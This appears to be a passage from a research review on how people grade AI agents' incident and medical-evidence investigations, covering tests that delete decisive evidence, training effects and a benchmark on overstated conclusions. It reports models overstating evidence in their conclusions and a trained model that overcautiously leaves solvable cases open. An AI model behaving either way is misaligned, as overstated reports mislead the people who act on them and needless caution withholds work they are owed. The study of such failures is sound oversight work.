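| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on example investigations | 52% | 26% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 77% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 35% |

In one case, the official cause was a faulty connector that could disable a car's side air bags. The researchers removed the record of a campaign to repair the connectors and the results of crash tests with the air bags disabled. The trained model then left the case open because the remaining warranty claims showed only a possible fault, while the untrained model closed it based on those claims alone.

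Gemini's results may look worse than they should because some files may have contained other evidence for the same conclusion. But in 20 cases where a check found no sign of such evidence, including some server incidents, Gemini closed at least as many cases with the grounds deleted as with them present. GPT-6 Sol's large drop is partly due to the test's design, which deleted the items that model had relied on. With only 23 cases, the difference between Gemini and the trained model could also be due to chance.

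A team could test an outside grader in the same way. The team would delete the decisive items from one copy of each solved case and the same number of unimportant items from another copy, then check that the grade falls only for the copy missing the decisive items.

### What training improved and what it cost

Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 545 example investigations written by GPT-6 Sol. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for deciding correctly whether to close a case, with small penalties for errors of form. The table gives results on the 64 test cases, and GPT-6 Sol judged the answers.

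| | Untrained | Trained on examples | After reinforcement learning | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right cause | 54% | 56% | 62% | 84% |
| Overstated the evidence | 97% | 35% | 38% | 91% |
| Right cause without overstatement | 3% | 43% | 36% | 9% |
| Causal claims backed by evidence it had read | 26% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| Addressed other explanations | 19% | 38% | 17% | 53% |
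| Determined cases closed | 81% | 45% | 81% | 100% |
| Undetermined cases left open | 19% | 93% | 85% | 59% |

The examples made the model more careful but hardly better at finding causes. It became too cautious, closing fewer than half of the cases it should have closed. In one of these cases, a plane lost power because a valve left in the wrong position had cut off its fuel. The file contained a test showing this, but the model misread it and left the case open.

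The trained model's answers identified specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open, while Gemini's did so in all of the cases it left open.

Reinforcement learning corrected most of the excess caution, but it also made closing a case depend less on having the evidence. After this training, removing the grounds lowered the closure rate by 16 points instead of 26, and the model addressed other explanations less often. When the researchers added a judge's rating of every answer to the reward, the model closed only 17% of the determined cases, so a grade can be useful for checking an agent but a poor reward for training it.

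Choosing its own evidence also seemed to make the model more likely to reach a conclusion. On the 20 longest files, the version with reinforcement learning closed 93% of the determined cases when it chose what to read and 61% when it received the whole file. But its answers fully matched the main cause 8 of 60 times when it chose and 16 of 56 times when it had the whole file. The two setups also differed in their instructions and length limits, so choice may not explain the whole difference.

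### Conclusions worded more strongly than their grade

An agent can give the right certainty rating and still overstate its conclusion in the next sentence. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested this with 65 treatment questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight agents, none of which used a frontier model, searched the medical literature and answered each question three times. They could usually find the review itself in that literature.

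A separate model marked each answer against a checklist. The stated GRADE level had to be within one step of the review's, but the wording had to match the review's level exactly. The wording scale was much the same as GRADE's own, from a plain statement for high certainty to "very uncertain" for very low.

The agents missed the level in only 2% to 4% of runs, but their wording failed in 19% to 33%. In 78% of the answers with failed wording, the wording was too strong. A typical example is stating that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence is of low certainty. Wording failed in 48% of runs on low-certainty questions and 10% of runs on high-certainty ones. Even when agents had read the review, 18% of their answers were still worded too strongly.

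These figures may change because Gumus drafted the checklists alone, a physician review of them is still under way, and no physician has graded the answers. The main open question is whether a plain statement of little or no difference should count as overstatement. Of the 202 answers counted as having overly strong wording, 92 contain such a statement. The 202 include answers from a second experiment in which the review was hidden. Using a different model as the judge barely changed the failure rate, but both judges followed the same draft checklists.

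The wording check is also stricter than the level check. Suppose the review rates the evidence as low, and an answer calls it moderate and writes "probably", which is consistent with a moderate rating. The answer passes the level check but fails the wording check. Some wording failures may therefore be small errors in grading rather than careless wording.

An overseer shouldn't assume that an accurate grade at the end of a report will correct a confident sentence at the top. A rater should grade the exact sentence the agent wants people to act on, and rewrite it if the evidence supports only a weaker one.

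Missing evidence can also make a grade too low. One agent read a 2020 Cochrane review whose database record mentioned newer reviews, but it didn't look for them. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low, which may have suited what it had read, but the current review has high-certainty evidence of no difference.

In the second experiment, Gumus hid the Cochrane reviews and any literature published after each review's search date. An AI assistant examined 17 poor answers and found that 10 gave a lower certainty than the review did. In all 10, the agent had faithfully reported the evidence it was allowed to see. A low grade was reasonable given that evidence, even when the full evidence supported a higher one. A rater should therefore state whether a grade covers only the evidence the agent collected or all the evidence available.

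### The log, the missing checks and the next query

The log given to a rater should include queries that failed or returned nothing, and the exact wording of every query. Without the wording, the rater won't notice a test of the wrong port. Ordinary software can do some of the checking. Gumus used a program to compare the sources each agent cited with those it had retrieved, after a judge model made mistakes in both directions during a pilot. The program found 10 answers that cited something the agent had not retrieved. Eight of these were typos, so a person should check such flags before treating the citations as invented.

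For an outage, the rater could start the list of checks the agent didn't make with those often skipped in failed investigations, such as comparing the data with a healthy period and checking the calls between services. The list should also cover any obvious rival explanation, such as heavy traffic at the booking site. No such list is complete, and the hand check in *Cloud-OpsBench* shows that even a list written with knowledge of the answer can miss valid routes to a diagnosis.

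Lu and colleagues found some evidence that prompting for missing checks helps. Before the agent starts, their tool, DiagGuard, shows it what data is available and lists common mistakes. Before the agent concludes, DiagGuard prompts it to reconcile its answer with the evidence. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set. In a larger test on 400 incidents, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, while the agent processed about 80% more text.

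With DiagGuard, agents gave up on a data source after an error or empty result in 5% of investigations, down from 15%, but they misread signals about as often as before. Prompts therefore seem to help more with collecting evidence than with interpreting it. The agent checked its own work in these tests, so the results don't show how well an outside rater would do.

A rater who finds a gap in the evidence also needs to be able to order a check. Otherwise the rater can only lower the grade, even when one query would resolve the question. The right response depends on whether anyone can still get the missing evidence.

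| Missing evidence | Can anyone still get it? | What the rater should do |
|---|---|---|
| The port the login service's database used | Yes, with one query | Order the query before grading |
| The heap profile that timed out at the booking site | Probably, by trying again | Give a provisional grade and order another attempt |
| The small plane's maintenance records | Apparently not | Leave the cause undetermined |

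The drug-safety categories "conditional" and "unassessable" make a similar distinction.

During an outage, the rater may have time for only one check. It should usually be the one whose result would differ most between the agent's explanation and the strongest alternative. At the booking site, that was the traffic query, which would have taken seconds and could have been strong evidence for or against the leak. A fourth finding that fit both explanations would not have made the diagnosis much safer to act on.
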